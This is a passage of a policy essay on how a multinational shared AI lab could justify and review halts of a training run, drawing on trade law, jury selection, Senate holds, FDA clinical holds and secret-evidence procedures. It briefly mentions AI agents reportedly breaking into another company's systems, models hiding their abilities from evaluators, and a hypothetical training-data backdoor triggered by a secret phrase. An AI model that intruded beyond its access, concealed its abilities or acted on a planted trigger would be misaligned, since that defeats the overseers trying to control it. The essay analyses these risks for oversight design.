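If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, about seven times the cost of a 14-day halt, so the halt is reasonable even though every step is unlikely. If tracing the program reduced the first probability to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 0.1% and the expected damage to $100 million. That is less than the $140 million cost of another 14 days, so the member should let the run resume unless the tests had revealed another danger.

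A member shouldn't have to estimate the likelihood of harm on the first day of a halt. Under WTO law, a risk assessment for pests and plant diseases must evaluate how likely they are to spread, but one for contaminants in food must evaluate the potential for harm, which the Appellate Body in the hormones case understood as a possibility. A shared lab could accept a plausible possibility of harm for the first halt and require some estimate of likelihood before extending it. The estimate could be a rough range, since false precision would be easy to produce and hard to check.

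The lab's engineers should run the tests, because a member that wants a long halt has a reason to work slowly. The member should still be able to object if the engineers leave out a test that matters, since they may want to resume their run. The member could also state on a seventh line whether its national laboratory has seen similar traffic and how the laboratory responded, because a false answer would be easier to prove than a hidden motive.

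Having to fill in the page may not deter a determined liar, but it commits the member to an explanation that the others can test. If engineers found that a software update had opened the connections, and the member then gave a different reason for objecting, everyone could compare it with the original one.

### Where trade law is a poor guide

The WTO's dispute process is far too slow for disputes over a halted training run. In the fruit case, the United States requested consultations on 7 April 1997, according to the WTO, and the members adopted the final ruling on 19 March 1999, almost two years later. At $10 million a day, a halt of that length would cost the nine-member lab $7.1 billion. *EC – Hormones* took nearly 21 months from the creation of the first panel to the adoption of the ruling, and the Europeans kept their ban even after that. The United States imposed retaliatory tariffs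 in 1999, and the two sides reached a provisional settlement only in 2009.

WTO remedies also apply only to the future. A country that loses a case must change its measure. If it doesn't, the winner can negotiate compensation or ask for permission to retaliate, but it normally can't recover the trade it lost before the ruling. A country therefore has little reason to avoid an unjustified ban that it expects to lift before the judges rule. A 14-day halt would end before a WTO panel had met, and the lab would still have lost $140 million.

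The greatest difference may be that AI researchers have much less established science to rely on. The experts in *Japan–Apples* could use accepted ways to test fruit for bacteria, and international bodies publish standards for many foods. Even OpenAI took from May to July to understand its own agents' traffic. So if the small member couldn't explain its traffic by 10 March, that would not show that it had invented the danger.

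Members could narrow this gap by agreeing on tests for common alarms before a run begins, when no one knows which member would gain from a delay. For unexplained traffic, they could specify which logs to keep, how to isolate a saved copy and how many days each test should take. They would still have to improvise for an unfamiliar danger, and a reasonable time for review would then be much harder to judge.

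## Do written reasons deter pretexts or produce boilerplate?

Requiring people to give reasons can expose some pretexts, but probably only if the reasons have to be specific and whoever checks them has the power to act. If any plausible reason will do, or nobody enforces the requirement, people keep blocking things much as before.

A member that halts the shared run just to delay it can also fill in a one-page justification. Having to write one may deter such halts, because engineers can check its claims and other members can compare them with what the member does later. If it did, doubtful halts would become rarer, and reviewers would regularly catch false explanations. But a plausible reason takes almost no effort to write, so the requirement may have little effect. Members would then halt as often as before, their explanations would start to look alike, and reviewers would accept nearly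 all of them.

### When having to explain changes a decision

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on how people decide when they expect to justify themselves. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. It helps if people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, and cares more about how people reached the decision than how it turned out. People who find out they must explain themselves only after committing to a decision tend to defend what they have already done.

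A shared lab could meet some of these conditions. Its charter would warn every member in advance, and its reviewers could be experts. But a halting member could easily guess that the engineers want to resume their run, and it would write most of its explanation after committing itself by stopping the chips.

Accountability can also make people say what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise socially acceptable information over the most accurate information. An honest government might leave out a faint sign of danger because it expected the other eight governments to dismiss it.

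Most of this research concerns people who are trying to judge well. American jury selection is a better test of whether having to give reasons deters someone, such as a minister, who has already decided to lie.

### Lawyers who need a reason

In American trials, each side can remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use this power to exclude people because of their race. If the defence shows signs of discrimination, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is the real one. Like a member that halts the lab's work, the prosecutor has a legitimate power, may have a hidden motive, and has many respectable reasons to choose from.

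The Court made the duty easier to satisfy in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where a prosecutor said he had removed a Black man from the jury for having long hair and a beard. It held that a lawyer's reason doesn't have to be persuasive, or even plausible, when the lawyer gives it, though the judge can still disbelieve it afterwards.

Lawyers have since defended removals by saying that a juror came from Texas or had too much education. Judges reject some reasons. One Maryland judge refused to let a lawyer remove a group of white jurors, one of whom had reminded her of her Catholic school teacher. But *Race-Based Peremptory Challenges*, a study of federal appeals, found that 79% of those who claimed a lawyer had removed a juror because of race lost their cases.

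That figure doesn't show how many of the reasons were false. Some were presumably true, and appeals courts seldom overrule a trial judge's view of a lawyer's honesty. But *Whitewashing the Jury Box* reports that California courts rarely find a violation, although prosecutors there rely on racial and ethnic stereotypes to remove Black and Latino jurors. *It's Still About Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp) notes that Black people remain substantially more likely than others to be removed by these challenges. *The Batson Challenge* (Filip, 2024) describes *Batson* as "largely toothless" in creating diverse juries.

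Some judges agree. In 1996 an Illinois appeals court called the process a "charade" and joked that new prosecutors are surely given a manual of handy race-neutral explanations. The New Jersey Courts reproduce the passage.

The duty may still have changed how some lawyers think. *Race-Conscious Jury Selection* cites interviews and observation in the Midwest suggesting that *Batson* made lawyers more aware of the value of an inclusive jury, though most still relied on stereotypes.

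In 2018 Washington State adopted a stricter rule, General Rule 37. It presumes that certain common reasons for striking a juror are invalid, such as that the juror distrusts the police or lives in a high-crime neighbourhood. A lawyer who complains about a juror's demeanour needs the judge or the other side to confirm the behaviour. The judge must reject the strike if an objective observer could see race as a factor, whether or not the lawyer meant to discriminate.

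A shared lab could easily borrow the rule on confirmation by requiring a member that says a model behaved strangely to point to a log or a transcript. Listing suspect reasons is riskier, because an honest government with thin evidence might give one of them, such as "we need more time to study the results." Washington's objective observer test would be riskier still. Almost any halt by a state with a rival laboratory could look like a pretext, and wrongly rejecting a halt could be catastrophic, whereas wrongly keeping a juror usually does little harm.

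Judges can also compare how a lawyer treats different jurors. The American Statistical Association's *Batson's Blind Spot* describes the Mississippi trials of Curtis Flowers, in which the prosecutor asked Black prospective jurors an average of 29 questions each and the white jurors who were seated an average of one. In 2019 the Supreme Court noted that the state had removed 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have removed over six trials. That pattern was very hard to explain away, even though any single removal might have had an innocent explanation.

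### Debates after a UN veto

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Since 26 April 2022, the General Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to speak at all.

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), updated in August 2026, lists 20 vetoes since the rule began, or about 4.6 a year. The earlier rate is less certain. UN News' *Security Council veto should be ‘very last resort’* (2023) counts 58 vetoes from 2000 to April 2023, while another United Nations report on the same debate counts 44, perhaps because it treats a joint veto by Russia and China as one. Excluding vetoes cast after the rule began, those totals imply about 2.4 or 1.8 a year before it.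 States have therefore used the veto roughly twice as often since the rule began requiring them to face a debate.

The debates probably didn't cause the increase, but there is no sign that they deterred anyone. Half of the 20 vetoes concerned the war in Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN, and wars give states more occasions to use a veto. The recent rate also isn't unusual over a longer period. UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024) counts 320 vetoes since the UN was founded, or about four a year.

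The Assembly can't overturn a veto, and none of its 14 debates under the rule led to a resolution. Governments often defend their vetoes openly, which leaves no false reason for a debate to expose. A debate might be more embarrassing for a state that had claimed to be halting an AI run for safety than for one that openly sided with an ally.

### Senators who don't file

The US Senate is closer to a shared lab in one respect, because a single senator can delay everyone else's business. The Senate relies on unanimous consent to get through its work, so a senator can delay a bill or an appointment by telling party leaders they will object. Senators call this a hold, and for decades they could place one in secret.

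A 2007 law required senators to publish their holds, with reasons, but only after someone had objected on their behalf. They didn't have to publish a hold if they withdrew it within six session days. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* explains that two senators could stay anonymous indefinitely by taking turns placing a hold. In 2011 the Senate voted 92–4 for a stricter rule that requires senators to publish a hold within two session days of notifying their leader.

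Most senators seem to ignore the rule requiring them to publish their holds. *No Secret Holds Barred* (Musgrave, 2022) found only 123 published holds between 2011 and March 2022. Archives show that Republican senators alone placed 2,655 holds between 1985 and 1996. Even at Musgrave's cautious estimate of 100 holds per two-year Congress, senators should have published more than 500 since 2011. Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden, who had campaigned for the rule, filed 87 of the 123 themselves.

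The estimate rests on old records, and senators may now use holds differently. But many recent holds have gone undisclosed. In 2020 Senator Dan Sullivan blocked an Air Force general's promotion without publishing a notice, reportedly to press the Air Force to base aircraft in Alaska. A shared lab would want its members to admit this kind of bargaining.

Nobody with an interest in enforcing the rules has taken on the job. Roll Call's *Senate Ethics Panel Won't Investigate Use of Secret ‘Holds’* (2010) reports that the Senate's ethics committee declined to investigate violations of the 2007 law, and that its chief counsel warned that a finding of misconduct could turn the committee into a "policing agency". Party leaders could refuse to honour undisclosed holds, but their colleagues expect them to defend members' interests.

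Even a senator who complies may reveal very little. Musgrave reports that the 2011 rule dropped the duty to give reasons, but the Congressional Research Service describes the wording as largely unchanged. The calendar section headed *Notice of Intent to Object to Proceeding* lists the bill, the date and the senator's name but has no column for reasons.

Senators comply much better with the rules on their personal finances. They all have to file regularly, and the ethics committee has clear authority to enforce this. Musgrave suggests a similar system for holds. In a shared lab, every member could report each quarter on its national laboratory's training schedule and any runs it had paused. Reviewers could then compare a halt with what the member had reported before it had to justify that halt.

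### Drug trials that stop first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial by telephone, with an order called a clinical hold, and explain later. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, it must send a written explanation within 30 days and can order a hold only on listed grounds, such as an unreasonable and significant risk to patients. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, officials try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold.

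The FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for its drug reviewers, requires the hold letter to give the company specific reasons for halting the trial and the steps that would resolve them so the trial can restart. A senior official signs the letter, and a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer must record why. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why the hold remains. The company can also dispute the decision.

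In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications to test drugs and put 125 (about 9%) on hold within 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, and more than half of those applications became active within a year. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) identified 39 publicly disclosed holds on early cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 29 concerned toxicity and took a median of 74 days to resolve, while seven concerned manufacturing and took a median of 108 days. The sample is small and leaves out holds that never became public.

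Good records also make it easier to check complaints about overuse. In 2023 two members of Congress worried about a reported increase in holds on cell and gene therapies, and thought discussion could have avoided some of them. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reported FDA figures showing that holds fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. These figures contradict the reported increase, though some of the 70 holds may still have been unnecessary.

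The FDA doesn't run a rival drug company, so it has much less reason to invent a danger than the small member in the nine-state example. Its record shows that an agency can stop work immediately and still give specific reasons, but not whether having to give reasons would deter a member from lying. Its deadlines would also be too expensive for a shared lab, where 30 idle days cost $300 million and 74 cost $740 million.

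### What makes a reason worth demanding

| Institution | What the person blocking must explain | Who can respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury selection under *Batson* | Any race-neutral reason | The judge, who can refuse the removal | Most challenges to the stated reasons fail on appeal |
| UN veto debates | Nothing, though the state may speak | The Assembly, which can't overturn the veto | Vetoes became more frequent |
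| Senate holds | The bill and the senator's name, with few details about motive | Party leaders, who rarely enforce the rule | Senators publish few holds |
| FDA clinical holds | Specific reasons and the steps to end the hold | The company, which can answer or dispute them | Many trials resume within a year |

The four institutions suggest that a lab needs both specific reasons and a reader who can act on them, although they differ in too many other ways to prove what works. A powerful reader isn't enough, because a judge can reject the removal of a juror but may have only a vague reason to test. Publication doesn't explain why written reasons deter pretexts better in some institutions than in others. UN debates are completely public and seem to deter nobody, while the FDA sends its letters to the company and outsiders often learn of a hold only from the news. Publishing the reasons for a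 halt to all members of the lab would help mainly by letting them compare one halt with another.

Specific answers help because each one gives the review panel another chance to catch a lie. Suppose the panel has a 10% chance of disproving any single answer in a pretext. It would catch a liar who gave one reason 10% of the time, but one who had to give six answers

1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47, or 47% of the time.

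If the pretext gained the small member $50 million, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $500 million to about $107 million. But honest members make mistakes, and if each honest answer had a 2% chance of looking like a lie, asking for six would raise the risk of a wrongful finding from 2% to 11%. The panel should therefore penalise only statements that the member knew were false. The real benefit of asking for six answers would also be smaller, because the calculation treats the answers as independent and a careful liar would tell the truth wherever it could.

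### A few lines now, a full statement later

A lab can already demand specific reasons without slowing an emergency stop, because the one-page justification isn't due for 24 hours. But the member calling the halt should also state what prompted it in the few lines that order it, and should have to finish any corrections to the page by the end of the third day. If the other members vote on day 7, they then have four days to test the final version.

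The first few lines are valuable because the member writes them before it knows what the engineers will find. A prosecutor in a *Batson* dispute gives a reason only after the other side has objected, and so can choose one that avoids the objection.

An honest explanation may still change, for example if engineers trace suspicious traffic to a faulty update. The panel should welcome such a correction, especially since people tend to defend decisions they have committed to. It should be more suspicious if the member replaces a disproved reason with a new one without new evidence. Withdrawing the halt should not cancel the later review, or a member could delay the lab's work for three days, at a cost to the lab of $30 million, without being held accountable.

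A halt should end automatically if the member that called it hasn't filed its statement within 24 hours, because the Senate's experience shows how easily colleagues overlook a missing statement. The engineers would then restart the run. Any other member could extend the deadline once, by a day, in case an attack or a technical failure had cut off the halting government. An unexplained halt would therefore last at most two days and cost at most $20 million.

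Someone still has to read the written reasons closely enough to notice a lie. The other eight governments can end the halt, but they may be too quick to reject a good explanation because they share the halt's cost, and some may lack the experts to recognise a bad one.

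## Who should review a contested halt, and how fast?

A shared lab should appoint about fifteen independent experts in advance and draw five of them by lot for each contested halt. The experts would already know the lab, so they could start within hours. Drawing lots would make it hard for a government to win over the right five. The panel should advise on whether the evidence supports the halting member's concern and leave it to someone else to decide whether the member lied. A week is probably long enough for useful advice, though not for a full investigation.

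### Standing and ad hoc panels

A review panel can be standing, formed before any dispute arises, or ad hoc, formed to deal with a particular one. Many large construction projects use standard contracts from FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, that send disputes to a board of one or three people. Under some of FIDIC's 1999 contracts, the parties formed the board only after a dispute arose, and had 28 days to do so. In 2017 FIDIC made standing boards the norm in its main contracts. A standing board visits the site regularly, so it already knows the project when a dispute arises.

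A board's decision binds the parties immediately, even if one of them later goes to arbitration. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes such boards, has claimed that about 98% of the disputes they hear go no further. Parties may sometimes accept a poor decision because arbitration is expensive, so the figure doesn't show that the boards are right 98% of the time.

A standing panel is easier to lobby because governments know who is on it. They have years to offer its members jobs or research grants, and the members may become friendly with the engineers whose run they have to assess. An ad hoc panel is harder to capture in advance, but the governments would choose its members already knowing which finding they wanted. The halting member could also prolong its halt by objecting to every candidate.

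Drawing lots avoids most of both problems. Suppose a government has won over three of the fifteen experts. The chance that a random panel of five includes all three, and so has a captured majority, is

C(12, 2) / C(15, 5) = 66 / 3,003, or about 2%.

If the same three sat on a fixed panel of five, they would control every review.

The panel also needs a quorum small enough that absences rarely delay a review, such as three of its five experts. If each expert has an 80% chance of being available at short notice, all five will be available only 33% of the time, but at least three will be available 94% of the time.

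### How quickly outsiders can decide

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) lets companies ask for an emergency arbitrator when they can't wait for a full tribunal. The Court of Arbitration for Sport sends a group of arbitrators to each Olympic Games and picks a panel from them when a dispute arises. The court calls this its ad hoc division, but the arbitrators are in place beforehand, much like the fifteen experts.

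There is also one comparable review in AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), 37 days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

| Review | Time taken or allowed | Cost if the nine-member lab stood idle throughout |
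|---|---|---|
| FIDIC dispute board | 84 days | $840 million |
| Hugging Face investigation | 37 days | $370 million |
| ICC emergency arbitrator | About 2 days to appoint, then 15 to decide | $170 million |
| Olympic arbitrators | 24 hours, though the court can extend this | $10 million |

Emergency reviewers can refuse requests. In the ICC's review of its first 80 emergency applications, arbitrators granted at least part of the request in fewer than a third of cases. The Olympic division handled 28 cases at the 2016 Games in Rio, so its deadline is workable even when the division is busy.

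The Olympic arbitrators are fast partly because they can answer a narrow question and leave the rest for later. In February 2022 they decided within a few days that the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva could keep competing in Beijing after a positive drug test. They ruled only on whether to suspend her for the time being, and a full panel disqualified her nearly two years later. A shared lab can likewise leave the question of abuse for later.

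A technical panel will need more than 24 hours because it has to run tests. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI originally gave them two days, then invited them back twice. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A review panel would probably need AI agents too. If the halt concerned a model that might be hiding its abilities, the panel should at least use a different model to read the logs.

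In six days, the three researchers produced a useful account of what the agents had done, but tracing the causes takes longer. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities and employs two of the researchers, says a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A panel with one week should therefore ask whether the concern still needs investigation, rather than try to explain everything the model did.

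### Reviewers inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators resemble a standing panel, except that the company they assess chooses them.

Anthropic has gone further so far. By 15 October it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

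OpenAI signed more limited agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. It can examine training data, code and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

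Critics say this falls well short of the September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

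A shared lab's panel would need broader access, because the engineers and most of the members want the run to resume. The panel should be able to read every log and internal message about the run, test any saved copy of the model, and interview any employee without a manager present. If managers chose the interviewees, they could leave out engineers who shared the halting member's concern.

Employees also need protection if they help the panel. OpenAI has fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees less willing to speak openly.

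### Who appoints and pays the experts

Members could nominate experts for the panel, and each candidate would need the approval of six of the nine governments. If each member appointed its own experts, the panel might repeat the disagreement between the governments. An outside scientific academy could fill any seat still empty after three months. Experts would serve one fixed term, say six years, so that none had to please a government to be reappointed.

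To limit conflicts of interest, the lab could exclude anyone who had worked for a member's national laboratory in the past two years or held shares in one, and bar experts from joining one for two years after their term. It can't exclude every citizen of a member state, because that might rule out many of the best AI researchers. The halting member could also remove one of the five experts drawn for its case without giving a reason, and the other eight members together could remove one.

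Future jobs and takeovers matter as much as fees. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that AI companies give METR access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it, even if other donors pay the evaluator's staff.

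A shared lab can easily afford its own experts. Fifteen experts at $500,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, less than the cost of one idle day. Members should pay several years in advance so that no government can withhold money because it dislikes a finding.

### A panel that closed before anyone used it

Under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts was supposed to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. If the panel confirmed such a claim, OpenAI's large revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would end.

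The companies replaced the agreement six months later. Under the new terms of 27 April 2026, the payments run until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) confirms that the panel no longer exists. There is no public record of it ever making a ruling. On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived, but by then nobody had a contractual duty to check the claim.

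The two companies could abolish the panel because no one else had a say. The members of a shared lab could do the same, so its charter should make changes to the panel apply only to later halts. Otherwise, eight governments that expected an inconvenient finding might remove the experts before they could report it.

The panel might also have struggled to answer its question. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* contrasts OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a 2023 contract that reportedly required the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. AI researchers could help judge whether a system meets the charter's definition, but accountants would be the main experts needed to judge the profit test. A panel that reviews a halt likewise needs a question its members know how to answer.

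### Evidence and motive

Technical experts can judge whether evidence supports a concern without establishing why someone raised it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and revealed little about the overall risk. METR could reach that view without deciding whether Anthropic believed its own report. WTO judges similarly check whether a government's scientific reasoning is coherent without establishing why the government acted.

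Machine-learning researchers are no better than anyone else at judging whether a member acted in good faith, because most of the evidence is outside the lab's logs. It is in messages between ministers, a demand for a concession or the release schedule of a national laboratory.

Weak evidence doesn't prove that a halt was a pretext. Suppose 20 of every 100 halts are pretexts, and the panel finds that the evidence doesn't support the concern in 80% of the pretexts and 40% of the honest halts. That makes 16 pretexts and 32 honest halts, so if the lab penalised every member whose evidence fell short, it would penalise two honest members for every dishonest one.

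The panel can still provide facts to whoever judges the motive. If a member claims that the logs show 412 connections to an unknown server and they show none, the panel should report that the claim is false. It can't tell whether the minister knew the claim was false or trusted a careless official. A separate group of judges or arbitrators could spend several weeks finding out, with power to request documents from the halting government. Separating the two reviews would also let the technical experts call evidence weak without worrying that they were accusing a state of lying.

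### Advice or binding findings?

Many clinical trials have a data monitoring board that, unlike the researchers, can see which patients received which treatment. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the results suggest that the treatment is harmful or clearly effective. The sponsor makes the decision, but usually follows the recommendation because ignoring a safety warning would be hard to defend.

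Advice from a panel could substantially increase the share of justified halts that a shared lab confirms. In the earlier voting example, members confirmed only 72% of justified halts because a quarter of real dangers looked like pretexts to everyone except the halting member. Suppose a panel recognises 80% of the dangers that the other members missed, and its report makes each member as likely to vote for the halt as if it had understood the danger itself. The lab would then confirm about 90% of justified halts.

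The panel would also make mistakes. If it wrongly supported 10% of pretexts and governments believed it, the share of pretexts that survived the vote would rise from 4% to about 13%. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for missing fewer real dangers.

An advisory finding is better than a binding one, as long as it affects what happens when governments do nothing. A binding finding would prevent eight governments from ignoring good advice to save money, but it would also give five experts control over a project that nine states own, and governments would then try much harder to influence them. If the finding were advisory and at least three experts thought the evidence supported the concern, the halt could continue unless six of the other eight members voted to end it, so a government that abstained would be helping to keep the chips idle.

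Experts reviewing a halt may well disagree. In late 2003 the board monitoring a large American trial of oestrogen in older women was divided over whether to stop it. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, had the authority to decide, so the board's disagreement did not block a decision. It ended the treatment in early 2004.

A simple majority vote can hide how much risk some experts see. Suppose three of the five experts see no danger, while two think there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The majority would reject the concern, but the average estimate is 0.8%, which makes the expected damage $800 million, far more than the $140 million cost of another 14 idle days. The panel should therefore publish each expert's estimate and explain where the experts disagree, especially if a test could settle the disagreement.

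### A timetable for the nine-member lab

The timetable below gives the panel six days to report. A majority of the panel can postpone the vote once if an unfinished test could change the result, but the halt still ends on day 14 unless the members confirm it.

| Time after the chips stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The lab preserves the logs and all saved copies of the model. |
| 6 hours | The lab has drawn five experts and checked them for conflicts of interest. |
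| 12 hours | The other members' chance to cancel the halt as frivolous or abusive ends. Cancelling takes seven of their eight votes. |
| 24 hours | The halting member files its one-page justification. Engineers begin the tests it lists, under the panel's supervision. |
| Day 2 | The panel adds any tests that are missing. |
| End of day 3 | The halting member makes its final corrections. |
| Day 6 | The panel reports that the evidence supports the concern, doesn't support it, or isn't yet sufficient to tell. |
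| Day 7 | The members vote, unless the panel has postponed the vote. |
| Day 12 | After a postponement, the panel publishes its second report. |
| Day 13 | The members hold the postponed vote. |
| Day 14 | Training resumes unless the members have confirmed the halt. |

In the unexplained network traffic example, the longest test took five days, so it would finish just in time for the first report. The extra week is for tests that fail or give unexpected results.

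Sometimes the panel would still be unable to tell after 12 days. The members would then have to vote on whether to keep investigating, knowing what each expert thought and which tests remained. The timetable also depends on the experts seeing everything the halting member relied on, but a government that learned of the danger from a spy might refuse to share that evidence.

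## How can a member justify a halt with secret or hazardous evidence?

A member that can't publish its evidence should turn it into a test that reviewers can run themselves, or show it to a few reviewers whom the governments have already cleared to read secrets. If it does neither, its halt should end after about three days. Otherwise any member could keep the run halted by claiming to know something it can't share, and nobody could prove it wrong.

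### Three reasons to withhold evidence

Suppose the small member's intelligence service has an agent inside a criminal group. The agent reports that the group has tampered with the shared lab's training data so that the model will obey anyone who types a secret phrase. If the member told eight other governments how it knew this, the criminals might find out and kill the agent. Very few people should read the report, and they need experience judging whether a source is reliable.

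Evidence can also reveal a member's capabilities. Its national laboratory may have discovered the tampering with a method that no competitor has, or its military may have found it by breaking into a foreign network. The member would then want to keep the evidence from the other members, so their officials would be the wrong reviewers, however discreet they were. Independent experts with no ties to a competing laboratory would be better.

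Finally, some evidence could help a reader cause harm. The secret phrase would let a thief control the model, and a transcript of the model's instructions for making a virus more contagious would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. All nine governments can safely know that the transcript exists, but only a few biologists need to read it.

A liar can also cite any of these good reasons for secrecy. In the earlier example, a panel with a 10% chance of disproving each of six answers caught 47% of liars. If liars could keep four of the six answers secret, the panel would catch only 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%. The penalty needed to deter a pretext worth $50 million would rise from about $107 million to $263 million. Claiming a secret source is also easier than forging a log, because the engineers can compare a log with their own copy.

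### Turning a secret into a test

The small member could give reviewers the secret phrase without saying where it came from. The reviewers would type it into an isolated copy of the model, then try harmless phrases for comparison. If the model followed dangerous orders only when given the secret phrase, the reviewers wouldn't need to know about the agent.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have misheard the phrase or the criminals might have changed it. The engineers could then compare the training data with an older copy. Even a successful test might expose the agent, since the criminals could guess from the halt that somebody had betrayed them.

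The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, combined secret evidence with its own measurements in North Korea. Samples its inspectors took there in 1992 suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. American intelligence had found two sites that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both, and North Korea refused.

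The agency then showed satellite images to its Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the images showed a waste area that was later covered with earth, grass and trees. The images persuaded the Board to back the inspection. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement, and in May the UN Security Council called on the country to comply.

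North Korea still kept the inspectors out. In November Blix told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not accused the country of diverting material for weapons but couldn't rule it out, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The secret evidence had persuaded the other governments but didn't establish what North Korea had done. A shared lab would be in a better position because its reviewers could examine the model without the suspect's permission.

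The samples mattered because secret evidence can be detailed and still be false. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, who had made the story up. Reviewers who read only the record of his interviews might well have believed him too.

### Who reads what a test can't replace

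Some secrets don't lead to a test. If the agent reported only that the group had bribed one of the lab's engineers, for example, reviewers would have to read the original report. Governments should vet all fifteen experts on the review panel before a run begins, and raise any objections then. If they could object after the lab drew five experts by lot, the halting member could choose its own reviewers by refusing to clear the others. The five experts, or just two of them if the source was in great danger, would read the report in a secure room and question the officials who collected it. They would tell the other members only whether the report supported the halt.

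The United Nations has a similar arrangement for its sanctions on people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. An independent Ombudsperson reviews requests to be removed from the sanctions list and reports to a committee of governments. The United Nations says the Ombudsperson needs the classified information behind a listing to review it properly, even when nobody else may see that information.

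*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the committee had granted 71 requests to lift sanctions and denied 31 after an Ombudsperson's review. This suggests that governments will often remove a sanction after someone independent has examined the case. It doesn't show that the 71 original listings were wrong, because some of the people may have cut their ties to terrorism after they were listed.

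The Ombudsperson still depends on what governments choose to share. By then the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for reading classified information. The United States signed one only in November 2015, more than four years after Switzerland signed the first, and neither Russia nor China is on the UN's list. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer requests for information. Malanjum recommends settling the terms of access before a case begins, because the deadlines leave little time afterwards. A shared lab could refuse to consider secret evidence from any member that had not signed such an arrangement before the run.

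Reviewers who hear only from the halting member may accept its story too easily. British courts deal with this problem by appointing a special advocate when the government wants to use secret evidence against someone. The advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who represents that person's interests. The advocate reads the evidence and first argues that the government could safely disclose more of it, then challenges the rest at a closed hearing, which the person and their own lawyers can't attend. After reading the evidence, the advocate normally needs permission to discuss the case with the person.

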